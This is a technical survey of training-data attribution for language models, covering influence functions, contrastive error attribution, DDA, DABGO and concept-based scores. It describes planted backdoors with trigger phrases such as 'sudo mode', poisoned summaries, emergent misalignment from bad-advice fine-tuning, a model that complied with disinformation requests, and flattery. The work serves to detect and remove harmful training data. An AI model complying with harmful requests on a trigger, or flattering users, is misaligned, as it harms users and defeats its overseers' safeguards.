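In another test, Li and colleagues planted backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a model comply with harmful requests. The influence methods' top-ranked example contained the right trigger phrase 72% to 82% of the time when there was one phrase, and 16% to 43% of the time when there were five. They also tested whether the top-ranked example belonged to the same category as the query. The influence methods did well for arithmetic problems but poorly for emotions and grammatical transformations, while representation similarity did well on all three.

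The category test favours representation similarity because it treats resemblance as influence, but an example from another category can still change the model substantially. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples each method had selected, and the models trained on representation similarity's choices did better for emotions and grammar. That shows those examples are good to learn from, but not that they shaped the original model.

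### Why the scores fail

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. One is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost useless. If the loss curves in only a few directions (a Hessian of low rank), even light damping leaves little more than a dot product divided by λ. This fits the near-identical results for LiSSA and the plain dot product. But low rank alone doesn't make the Hessian irrelevant, because the training gradients may lie in exactly those few curved directions. With λ = 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the damped inverse in that direction is 0.099, while 1/λ is 10.

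Another reason is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, while that of representation similarity stayed high.

They consider the third reason the most fundamental because influence functions are defined through changes in parameters, which may not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters a distance of 0.13 and raised its rate of harmful answers by 91 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved them the same distance but changed the rate by only 0.24 points, so the distance moved is a poor guide to behaviour. However, an influence score depends on the direction of the change, because it multiplies the change by the query's gradient, and the experiment didn't measure direction. The results are good evidence that these methods fail at these tasks,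 but weaker evidence about why they fail.

Yu and colleagues found a more specific cause in October 2026. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. For constant functions, TRAK's top results included about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods stayed below 35% throughout. BM25 did well because each function has a distinctive name.

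The problem comes from the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next word. Its gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so a word that the model predicts with 99% confidence contributes a hundredth of what it otherwise would. After fine-tuning, the model is often this confident about the word that states the invented fact. Yu and colleagues instead used the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks this factor. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring words instead of all its words. In one hard setting, with 50 documents per fact and many misleading look-alikes, a plain dot product found 1% of the right documents. It found 35% with the new loss, 30% with the selected words and 100% with both.

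Look-alikes are a problem for many other methods. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than a hundred unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, then made the test harder by adding safe answers to the same kind of request, such as refusals. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 62.7 to 37.2 for *LESS* and from 98.9 to 58.5 for representation similarity. For Wildguard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, the area fell only from 82.7 to 81.7.

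Plain scores can also work. Jiao and colleagues planted false facts by replacing one company or place with a related one, such as Microsoft with Google. On the same model, ranking by the cosine between gradients put 63% of the relevant examples in the top 50 results, compared with 31% for BM25 and 23% for the dot product. Gradient length seems to account for much of the difference between the two gradient scores.

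### Subtracting the score for a corrected output

The summary with "China" in it has one wrong word and many right ones, and a plain score measures what made all of them likely. Ladhak and colleagues remove most of the shared part by scoring each training example twice, once for the wrong output ŷ and once for a corrected output y, with the same input x:

contrastive score of z = S(z; x, ŷ) − S(z; x, y)

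Here S can be any attribution score that is positive for proponents. If it is the dot product of gradients, the two terms combine:

∇L(x, ŷ) · ∇L(z) − ∇L(x, y) · ∇L(z) = [∇L(x, ŷ) − ∇L(x, y)] · ∇L(z)

The contrastive score is therefore an ordinary score with the difference between the two losses as its query. Since each loss is minus a log-probability, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the corrected output's probability to the wrong output's. A positive score means that a training step on z makes the wrong output more likely relative to the corrected one.

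Suppose the model has two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 1) for the wrong output and (3, −1) for the corrected output. The table compares a clean example on the same topic with a planted error.

| Training example | Its gradient | Score for the wrong output | Score for the corrected output | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, same topic | (2, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Planted error | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

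The plain score ranks the clean example first, by 6 to 4, but the contrastive score ranks the planted error first, by 2 to 0. Both outputs have the same gradient along the first parameter, so that component cancels in the subtraction, which leaves (0, 2). A correct summary that pushed the model towards "England", with a gradient of (1, −1), would have a contrastive score of −2.

The same algebra works with an inverse Hessian between the gradients. It doesn't work for the cosine in TrackStar, because each query's gradient is divided by its own length, so the difference between two cosines is generally not the cosine for the difference between the two query gradients. The algebra still works if only the training gradient is divided by its length.

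In real text, the gradients of the words shared by both versions don't cancel completely. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so the words before the correction have the same gradients in both versions, and these cancel exactly. The words after the correction are also the same, but they follow different text, so their gradients cancel only approximately. When "China" is the first word of the summary, this is true of every other word in the summary.

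This is why Ladhak and colleagues ask a person to edit the wrong output as little as possible. If the person wrote a new summary from scratch, the difference between the gradients would mostly reflect the change of wording. (Sindlinger and colleagues use the same subtraction with minimal pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.)

### Why the contrast matters for text but not for two classes

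Another argument for the subtraction is that making a wrong output less likely doesn't necessarily make the right one more likely. Suppose the summariser gives "China" a probability of 0.6, "England" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. If deleting some examples changed these to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55, then by a plain score this would be a large success, because "China" is half as likely as before. But "China" is still twice as likely as "England", so the contrastive score correctly shows no change.

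This can't happen with only two possible outputs. If the wrong class has probability p, the right one has 1 − p, and the gradients of the two losses are

∇L(wrong) = −∇p / p

∇L(right) = ∇p / (1 − p)

In a two-class classifier that gives the wrong label probability p, subtracting the corrected label's loss gradient from the wrong label's gives −∇p / [p(1 − p)], which is ∇L(wrong) / (1 − p). The contrast therefore multiplies every training example's score by the same positive number, 1/(1 − p), so the ranking for a single query and checkpoint doesn't change. Ladhak and colleagues suggest this is why researchers, who had mostly studied classifiers, had paid little attention to contrastive scores.

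The result is also the gradient of the log-odds loss that Yu and colleagues use. For a single word, that loss compares the word with all the alternatives combined, whereas the contrastive score compares it with only one.

### Loss differences and a classifier

Ladhak and colleagues combined the contrast with two further changes and called the whole method Contrastive Error Attribution (CEA). The first of these avoids computing a gradient for every training example. They make two copies of the model and train one for a few steps on the corrected outputs, which gives parameters θʸ, and the other on the wrong outputs, which gives θ^ŷ. The score of a training example is the difference between its losses in the two copies:

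score of z = L(z, θʸ) − L(z, θ^ŷ)

An altered summary should have a higher loss in the copy that has practised writing "England" than in the copy that has practised writing "China", so its score should be positive. For a single small step at learning rate η, the copies differ by

θʸ − θ^ŷ = η [∇L(x, ŷ) − ∇L(x, y)]

and the difference in the loss on z is approximately this vector's dot product with ∇L(z), which is η times the contrastive score. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, the copies differ by (0, 0.2). The clean example scores 0 and the planted error scores 0.2, the same ranking as before.

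This works because a dot product is symmetric. To first order, training on z changes the loss on the query by the same amount as training on the query changes the loss on z. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) applies this symmetry more generally. There are usually far fewer queries than training examples, so the method saves computation by taking gradient steps on the queries and only computing losses for the training data. In a test of detecting data leakage in small photographs, it detected every case, while influence functions detected 30%. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares a copy trained towards an output with a copy trained away from it, so it doesn't need a correction.

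With larger or repeated steps, the loss difference is no longer close to the dot product. The difference still identifies training examples whose loss rises when the model's errors are corrected, but Ladhak and colleagues say only that such examples are "associated with" the errors. An example the model never trained on would also get a score.

The other change is to train a classifier on the scores. Ladhak and colleagues found that the contrastive ranking is very precise at the top but becomes less precise after about half of the errors have been found. They therefore label the 500 highest-scoring examples as errors and the 500 lowest as good data, fine-tune a separate text model, Electra, to tell them apart, and use it to rank the whole training set. In the England–China case, the lowest scores probably belong to correct summaries about England. Electra can then learn the simple pattern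 of an article about England paired with a summary about China, and apply it to examples whose scores were noisy.

This is useful for cleaning data, but the final ranking no longer measures how much each example contributed. Electra gives an altered summary a high score because it looks like other altered summaries, even if that summary had no effect on the model.

### Results on the planted swaps

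CEA came close to a perfect score on the test, with a mean area under the precision-recall curve of 93.15. The individual areas were 94.14 for England–China, 90.32 for Wales–Scotland, 91.73 for Australia–France and 96.40 for London–Belfast. Ladhak and colleagues removed parts of CEA one after another for the London–Belfast swap to see which ones mattered.

| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve |
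|---|---|
| CEA | 96.40 |
| Without the classifier | 86.47 |
| Without the classifier or the contrast | 17.72 |
| TracIn | 2.05 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.83 |

The contrast makes by far the largest difference. Removing it lowers the score by 69 points, and adding both it and the classifier to TracIn brings TracIn close to CEA. Loss differences also help, scoring 17.72 on their own, which is low but higher than TracIn's 2.05. The ablation doesn't include TracIn with the contrast alone, so it is unclear how much of TracIn's improvement came from the classifier.

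The classifier matters more for the Wales–Scotland swap, where the area without it was only 68.55. Using ten wrong summaries instead of five raised this to 72.31, and using more than ten didn't raise it further.

The results depend somewhat on the settings. Ladhak and colleagues took three gradient steps from an early checkpoint. For England–China without the classifier, the area under the curve was 85.70 at the best checkpoint and 76.92 at the last. In the London–Belfast test, raising the learning rate twentyfold lowered the area from 86.47 to 81.06. All these areas are far above the baselines, so favourable settings can't explain the main result.

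A more serious concern is that the planted errors suit the method unusually well. Every altered summary contains the same substitution, and the correction reverses it, so the contrast isolates the word that all the planted examples share. Someone who knew the correction could find nearly all of them without a model, by searching for articles that mention England whose summaries mention China instead. Ladhak and colleagues gave the corrections to CEA and, in the ablation, to TracIn, but not to BM25. The test shows that subtracting a corrected output can separate a small error from its context, but a word-matching search with the same information might have done as well.

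### The same swaps in larger models

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated the four swaps with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Qwen2 and Mistral, and CEA did much worse. The table gives the range over the twelve combinations of model and swap. The paper calls the first measure recall, but the formula it gives is for precision.

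| Method | Precision at 500 (%) | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, rescaled | 15.4–24.2 | 52–61 |
| TRAK | 18.4–29.8 | 54–68 |
| CEA | 19.8–32.6 | 57–72 |
| BM25 | 34.8–50.8 | 69–78 |
| DDA | 62.6–71.2 | 82–94 |

In the original experiments, CEA's area under the ROC curve was between 97 and 100. Some of the drop may come from how Wu and colleagues set up the comparison. They compared 50 summaries containing the error with 50 they describe as outputs in which no error occurred. If the second group are summaries of other articles, and not minimal corrections of the first group, much of the wording unrelated to the error will not cancel. They also fine-tuned models that had already been trained extensively, and CEA's settings may not have suited those models.

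DDA, Wu and colleagues' own method, also compares the wrong output with the corrected one. It then averages each training example's scores over the fine-tuning checkpoints and subtracts the example's score in the base model, before fine-tuning. Two texts about football may have similar gradients because of what the model learned in pretraining, and the subtraction is meant to remove that similarity.

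This second subtraction was essential. For the England–China swap on Llama 2, DDA's precision was 71.0%. It fell to 45.8% when Wu and colleagues used a single checkpoint instead of the average, and to 15.8% when they left out the subtraction of the base model's scores. So on these models, contrasting outputs alone was not enough to find even the simplest kind of planted error.

### Natural errors

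Ladhak and colleagues also tested CEA on errors they had not planted. They trained BART-large, a bigger version of the same model, on summaries of New York Times articles. Its summaries often named people the articles did not mention. One, for instance, attributed a travel article about Naples to Michael Mewshaw, whose name does not occur in the text. The model learned to do this from its training data, where many of the newspaper's own summaries name the journalist or reviewer but the article text given to the model leaves the name out.

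They corrected 20 such summaries by hand, mostly by deleting the name, and used CEA to rank the training data. They then removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model and counted the summaries that mentioned a person who was not in the article. For comparison, they removed every training example in which an automatic name-tagger found the same kind of error. ROUGE-L measures how much the model's summaries overlap with the reference summaries.

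| Examples removed | Summaries with an invented person (%) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.05 | 44.54 |
| 23,000 chosen by the name-tagger | 7.14 | 44.94 |
| 50,000 chosen by TracIn | 17.86 | 41.16 |
| 50,000 chosen by BM25 | 14.81 | 43.67 |
| 50,000 chosen by BARTScore | 14.27 | 43.11 |
| 20,000 chosen by CEA | 11.90 | 43.82 |
| 50,000 chosen by CEA | 5.24 | 42.51 |

Removing 50,000 examples with CEA cut the error rate by 71% and lowered ROUGE-L by two points. The TracIn result is a useful control because it shows that deleting this much data doesn't reduce the errors by itself. Because the researchers retrained the model, the drop in errors is direct evidence that the examples CEA removed were, as a group, responsible for many of the invented names.

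CEA's list was not very selective, however. A random order gave an area of 17.75 under the precision-recall curve, so about 18% of the training examples must contain this error. If that 18% is the 23,000 that the name-tagger found, the whole training set has around 130,000 examples, and removing 50,000 deletes well over a third of it. More than half of those 50,000 contained no error that the tagger could find. The tagger misses some errors (it failed to recognise Jon Pareles, a music critic, as a person), but deleting so many apparently good examples may explain why ROUGE-L fell with CEA and rose slightly with the tagger.

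A similar experiment used E2E, a data set of restaurant descriptions written from tables of facts. Many of the descriptions leave out a fact or add one. Using five corrected outputs to choose which training examples to remove lowered the rate of semantic errors from 6.08 to 2.76, compared with 5.08 for TracIn and 1.43 for handwritten rules that detect the errors directly. The model's descriptions also became slightly closer to the references. The rules apply to roughly half of the training set, and each method removed as many examples as the rules did.

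CEA's rankings were much less accurate for natural errors than for planted ones.

| Errors | Precision-recall area, random order | Precision-recall area, CEA | ROC area, TracIn | ROC area, CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four planted swaps | 0.77 (mean) | 93.15 (mean) | 69–75 | 98–100 |
| Invented people | 17.75 | 44.72 | 57 | 75 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 50.49 | 71.60 | 63 | 65 |

On the restaurant descriptions, CEA's area under the ROC curve is barely higher than TracIn's. These errors are more varied: one correction moves a coffee shop from the city centre to the riverside and makes it English, and another adds "family-friendly". The difference between the two gradients therefore depends on which facts are wrong in the five queries, and training examples with other mistakes may have little in common with it. But retraining reduced the error rate by 55% with CEA and by 16% with TracIn.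 CEA's advantage is larger on this measure, perhaps because the area under the curve covers the whole ranking, while retraining depends only on which examples rank above the cut-off.

### Errors that do not come from bad examples

All these experiments start from errors that are known, or at least likely, to come from faulty training examples. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that CEA may be less useful if the data is clean but the model has learned a misleading pattern.

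Some errors in summaries come from pretraining. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) replaced the names in short biographies with names typical of other countries. Given a biography of a French sprinter under the name Naoki Tsukahara, a BART model fine-tuned on XSum wrote that the athlete was born in Tokyo. It made such mistakes for 27% of Asian names and 3% of American ones. Mistakes were more common for countries that the pretrained model more readily guessed from a name alone, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

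Fine-tuning on other news data sets made the mistakes rarer, but the pattern across countries remained. The fine-tuning data therefore seems to affect how often the model adds unsupported facts, while pretraining seems to affect which facts it adds. Contrastive scores for the fine-tuning data might identify examples that encourage the model to add unsupported facts in general, but they couldn't identify the source of the association between a name and Japan, because that source isn't in the fine-tuning data.

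Models can also make mistakes when every training example is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model that fits the statistics of its training text well will still produce some falsehoods, especially about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Comparing a wrong date with the right one would still produce a ranking of training examples, but deleting the top-ranked examples wouldn't teach the model the right date.

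In other cases, the identified examples do cause the wrong output but contain no mistake. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examines Olmo, a language model with publicly available training data, and finds that common facts tend to displace rarer ones in the model's output. A contrastive score could correctly identify texts about the more common fact as the cause of a wrong answer. CEA would then flag these texts as errors to delete, although they are true and the model needs them to answer other questions.

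## Attribution when no corrected output exists

Ladhak and colleagues needed only five to twenty corrected outputs, and they could correct their summariser's mistakes with small edits. Many unwanted outputs can't be corrected this way. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make money quickly and it recommends insurance fraud. No single word is wrong, and a good answer could be a list of odd jobs, a question about the person's skills or a refusal.

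### What a correction requires

To compute a contrastive score, someone has to know that the output is wrong and write a better version that is otherwise nearly the same. The choice of version affects what the score measures. If the fraud answer is compared with a refusal, ordinary advice in the training data may score highly, because the refusal gives no advice at all. A list of odd jobs also gives advice, so using it for the comparison focuses the score more on the recommendation of a crime.

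Accidental differences in style or length can also change the ranking. We can add a third parameter, for informal style, to the two-parameter example used for planted errors. The wrong output now has the gradient (3, 1, 1), a clean but informal training example has (2, 0, 1), and a planted error has (1, 1, 0). We average the loss over the words of an output and assume that the extra words in the long correction have no gradient.

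| Correction | Its gradient | Wrong minus corrected | Score of the clean example | Score of the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the wrong word | (3, −1, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Also makes the text formal | (3, −1, −2) | (0, 2, 3) | 3 | 2 |
| Also makes the text three times as long | (1, −0.33, 0.33) | (2, 1.33, 0.67) | 4.67 | 3.33 |

The planted error ranks first only with the minimal correction. With the formal correction, training examples score higher for being chatty. In the long correction, each shared word has a third of its former weight, so the gradients from those words no longer cancel. Summing the loss instead of averaging it would restore the cancellation, but in real text the extra words would add their own gradients.

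A hand-written reference can also fail because the model would never produce it. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small language model's habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He compared the gradient for producing "QZXBT" in the model's real responses with two possible queries. The first query came from places where the string occurred naturally, and its cosine with that gradient was between 0.11 and 0.30 in three training runs. For the second, he put the string at the start of a reply himself. Its cosine was between −0.11 and 0.002, so this query was useless in two runs and pointed the wrong way in the third.

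Sindlinger and colleagues needed the contrast for only two of the four grammatical phenomena they studied, so it isn't always worth this effort. When it is needed and nobody can write a good correction, several substitutes are available.

### Letting a judge score several outputs

One substitute is to let the model write both the bad answers and the good ones. We generate several outputs for the same prompt, have a judge (usually another language model) score each one for the unwanted behaviour, and weight each output's gradient by how far its score is from the group's average:

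query gradient = sum over the outputs k of (rₖ − r̄) ∇L(x, yₖ)

Here rₖ is the judge's score for output yₖ and r̄ is the mean score. The formula comes from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each output with others for the same prompt.

With two outputs, a bad one ŷ scored 1 and a good one y scored 0, the mean is 0.5 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The query gradient is then

½ [∇L(x, ŷ) − ∇L(x, y)]

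which is half the contrast between them. With one bad output and three good ones, it is three quarters of the difference between the bad output's gradient and the average gradient of the good ones. Averaging several references makes the accidents of any one wording matter less.

The weights also let us use a judge's score, which we can't differentiate with respect to the model's parameters because the judge scores finished text. We can instead differentiate the average score over all possible outputs, because the parameters determine how likely each output is. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) recommends this approach, known as a policy gradient, for selecting training data when the measure of success isn't differentiable. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the policy gradient's direction on average, but with only a few samples it removes a large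 component that all the outputs share.

Researchers have tested attribution from judged samples on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, 2025) used the attribution scores to filter the fine-tuning data. According to Quirke and colleagues, this reduced misalignment as much as, and in some cases more than, filtering with the harmful-content classifier WildGuard.

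In a larger follow-up, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of bad advice. They generated ten answers to each of 44 test questions, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 9. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the training data to remove, and retrained the model twelve times for each. The table gives the results for bad career advice.

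| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The ranking was informative in the middle as well as at the ends. Compared with models trained on a random tenth of the data, models trained on only the most influential tenth gave misaligned answers about 20 percentage points more often, and models trained on only the least influential tenth gave them about 20 points less often.

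WildGuard is a weak baseline here because it classifies all the bad advice as unsafe and isn't calibrated to rank unsafe examples against each other. A more informative comparison used an even mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard did, so the examples that look most harmful are not necessarily the ones that cause the most misalignment.

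The scores are also partly specific to the model. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice, and sometimes correlated negatively for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own.

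Some of the effect may have little to do with broad misalignment. Models trained on the least influential fifth also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad advice slightly less than 80% of the time instead of about 95%. The method may therefore partly find examples that teach bad advice efficiently.

Judge bias is the main risk. If a judge scores short answers as more harmful, the query will partly measure shortness, and adding more samples won't correct this. Paulo and colleagues used the same judge to build the query and to evaluate the retrained models, so a bias could make the filtering look more successful than it was. However, their judge's scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of a different model.

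The method also needs outputs with different scores. If all ten answers get the same score, every weight is zero. A behaviour that appears in one answer out of a thousand will be missing from ten samples 99% of the time.

### Replacing the output with a concept

Another approach is to look for training examples that strengthen a concept inside the model, without using the output's loss. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a direction v in these activations that corresponds to a concept such as malice. Such directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

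Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure how strongly a text x activates the concept, f(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) stands for the activations. They then use the gradient of f in place of the gradient of the query loss:

score of z = −∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that giving z more weight would strengthen the concept. The text x is still an output of the model, but its wording matters only through its effect on the concept.

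Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster methods by simplifying this formula. If we replace H with the identity matrix and ignore how the activations depend on the parameters, the formula measures only whether lowering the loss on z would move the activations along v. Projection Difference estimates this by comparing the activations for the training answer with those for the answer the model would have given, while Vector Filter uses only those for the training answer.

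| Method | What it measures | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect of z on the loss of an output | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect of z on the concept | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer) | 142 |
| Vector Filter | v · (activations for the training answer) | 57 |

The paper's twentyfold speed-up therefore applies only to Vector Filter. Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, and these times exclude computing the inverse curvature, which both also need. Vector Filter measures whether a training answer expresses the concept, which is a kind of resemblance. It gives such an answer a high score even if the model would have produced it anyway and training on it would change little.

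The main test used four fine-tuning sets, each half normal and half harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with wrong solutions. Kowal and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples, retrained a 7-billion-parameter model and had a judge rate its answers for "evil" on a scale of 0 to 100. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four sets. For insecure code, the model scored about 1 when trained on the whole set and about 10 when trained on only the examples Concept Influence ranked highest.

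The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were much less reliable for the mathematics set, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. A method that checks the text for malice can't flag a wrong sum, because nothing in it looks malicious. The gradient methods can still detect that training on the sum makes the model more malicious.

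On ordinary data, however, the simplest method, Vector Filter, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

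For a violent answer about revenge that happened to mention identity checks and privacy laws, ordinary influence functions highlighted training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence highlighted data about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, nearly all from the harmful half of the training data. But the ordinary influence functions used the loss on the model's most harmful answers, with nothing subtracted, so the experiments show that a concept is a better query than a plain output, but not that it is better than a set of judged samples.

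A badly chosen probe causes errors that are hard to notice. If the malicious texts used to build a malice probe were also blunter than the harmless ones, v will partly represent bluntness, and so will every score. The top-ranked examples may still look convincing, because many of them will be both blunt and malicious.

### Using the model before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning comes with a natural reference, the model as it was before. DDA, the method of Wu and colleagues, subtracts this model's scores from the averaged fine-tuning scores, a step they call debiasing:

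debiased score of z = average over the checkpoints i of S(z, q; θᵢ) − S(z, q; θ₀)

Suppose a clean football article scores 6 in the base model and 7 after fine-tuning, while a planted error scores 3 and then 6. The clean article scores higher both times, but the planted error's score rises by 3 and the clean article's by only 1.

Without this step, DDA's area under the ROC curve for the England–China swap on Llama 2 fell from 93.5 to 67.9. In a more general version, Wu and colleagues multiply the base model's score by an adjustable number. Results improved as this number rose and then levelled off, so the number doesn't need precise tuning.

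The derivation behind the subtraction is loose, because Wu and colleagues replace an unknown matrix in it with that single adjustable number. The subtraction also conflicts with TracIn, which adds the dot product at the starting parameters because that product estimates the effect of the first training step. Subtracting it removes similarity left over from pretraining, but also some real influence from the start of fine-tuning. The debiased score is therefore better suited to finding suspicious examples than to estimating what would happen if they were left out of training.

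DDA still requires knowing which outputs are wrong, because it contrasts wrong summaries with others. The DDA paper includes no test of the base model as the only reference. That approach couldn't work for a behaviour the base model already had, since the subtraction would remove the behaviour we want to trace.

The earlier model can also write the reference. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, studies a fault that OLMo 2 acquired during preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it complied if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

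Goodfire collected 150 such requests and, for each, subtracted the earlier model's activations for its refusal from those for the new, compliant answer. The researchers averaged these differences to get a probe, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched the probe. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%.

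That reduction was larger than Goodfire got with a version of *LESS* adapted to preference data or with a language-model judge, though both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed only a few pairs. The probe took 12 hours on one graphics processor, and the *LESS* version took 128.

A refusal is far from a minimal correction of a compliant answer, since it is usually shorter and different in tone. Averaging over 150 requests removes the features specific to each request, but not the features that refusals share. That was acceptable here because the fault was itself a change from refusing to complying. The same comparison would be a poor way to find out why a model's advice had become slightly worse.

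### Training towards and away from the output

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) uses only the output itself. The method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model and trains one for ten steps to make the output more likely (θ⁻) and the other for ten steps to make it less likely (θ⁺). It scores each training example by how much its loss differs between the copies, ignoring the sign:

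score of z = |L(z, θ⁻) − L(z, θ⁺)|

This looks like a contrast, but it isn't one. For a single small step at learning rate η, the difference inside the bars is approximately

−2η ∇L(q) · F⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where F is a rough, diagonal estimate of the curvature. This is proportional to a plain influence score for the whole output. Stepping both ways makes the estimate more accurate, because the errors of order η² cancel, but the words that have nothing to do with the mistake remain. For the football summary, DABGO would look for the origins of the whole sentence and not of the word "China".

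Ignoring the sign of the loss difference can also give the top rank to an example that pulls the model away from the query. In the earlier example with training numbers 0, 2, 4 and 10, the model predicts 4 and the query is 1. Moving the prediction 0.3 towards the query gives a loss on 10 that differs by 3.6 from the loss after moving it 0.3 away. This difference is larger than for any other training number, so 10 ranks first, although it pulls the prediction up, away from 1.

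The researchers trained small models on Wikipedia abstracts and on old books, then took one training step on each method's top-ranked passages and measured the relative change in the output's probability. With ten passages, the change on Wikipedia was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar, which did no better than random passages. On the books it was 355% for DABGO, 103% for BM25 and 56% for TrackStar. This measure also ignores the sign of the change and, like DABGO, relies on small updates to the finished model, so it favours DABGO.

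Retraining gives more independent support. For four outputs of the model trained on books, removing DABGO's top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retraining from scratch raised the loss more than removing the passages chosen by the other methods. This is evidence that many of DABGO's passages did support the outputs, although four outputs is a small sample.

Ten training steps take the models well beyond the range of the small-step formula, so the theory explains only part of what the method does. If the formula held, training in either direction alone would give the same ranking as using both. But with three Wikipedia passages, the change in probability was 23% for the copy trained towards the output, 83% for the copy trained away from it and 101% for both. The method also takes two passes over the training data for every query, so it can't be used on the largest data sets.

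### Averaging over many queries

If a behaviour appears in many outputs, we can add up their gradients without needing a reference output. The component that the gradients share accumulates, while the components specific to each output partly cancel. Suppose each of 100 gradients has a shared component of length 1 and an unrelated component of length 3 in a random direction. In the sum, the shared component has length 100, and the unrelated components have a combined length of about 30.

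But the samples often share a topic, format and language as well. Averaging over a hundred harmful answers in English strengthens the features of the answer format and the language as much as those of the harm. Paulo and colleagues weight their samples by centred scores for this reason. A plain average works best when the common features are the target, as when choosing data to improve a particular task. Engstrom and colleagues used the loss on a whole set of example questions and answers as the query. For two sets of exam and reasoning questions, models trained on the data they selected did better than models trained on data selected by *LESS* or on all the data.

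The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose one training example scores 4, 0 and 0 for three queries and another scores 2, 2 and 1. The second has the higher sum, but the first has the higher maximum. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) compares several such rules, including an average within each task followed by the maximum across tasks. If some tasks have generally high scores, examples for those tasks can take most of the places in the selection. One remedy is to draw examples at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, so that the selection includes some data for the low-scoring tasks.

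Averaging gradients also loses detail. If a chatbot agrees with one user that a tax is fair and with another that it is unfair, the average of the two gradients may keep the tendency to agree and cancel the opinions. That is useful for tracing flattery, but the average can't explain either individual answer.

### Choosing a reference

| Reference | What it needs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected output | Someone who knows the right answer and can make a small edit | The edit also changes style or length |
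| Judged samples | A judge, and outputs that differ in the behaviour | The judge's biases become part of the query |
| Concept direction | A probe or feature for the behaviour | The direction also represents something else |
| Model before fine-tuning | The earlier model, and a behaviour it lacked | Subtraction removes real influence |
| Ascent and descent | Only the output | The shared wording stays in the score |
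| Average of many outputs | Many examples of the behaviour | Common features dominate and details disappear |

We can test whether any chosen reference adds anything by comparing its results with a ranking of the training data that uses no query. When Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient length alone, precision was more than four times chance, and in two of three runs it at least matched the precision of the best method with a query. In his experiment, steps had large gradients when the responses to a prompt earned different rewards, and planting the behaviour created such differences.

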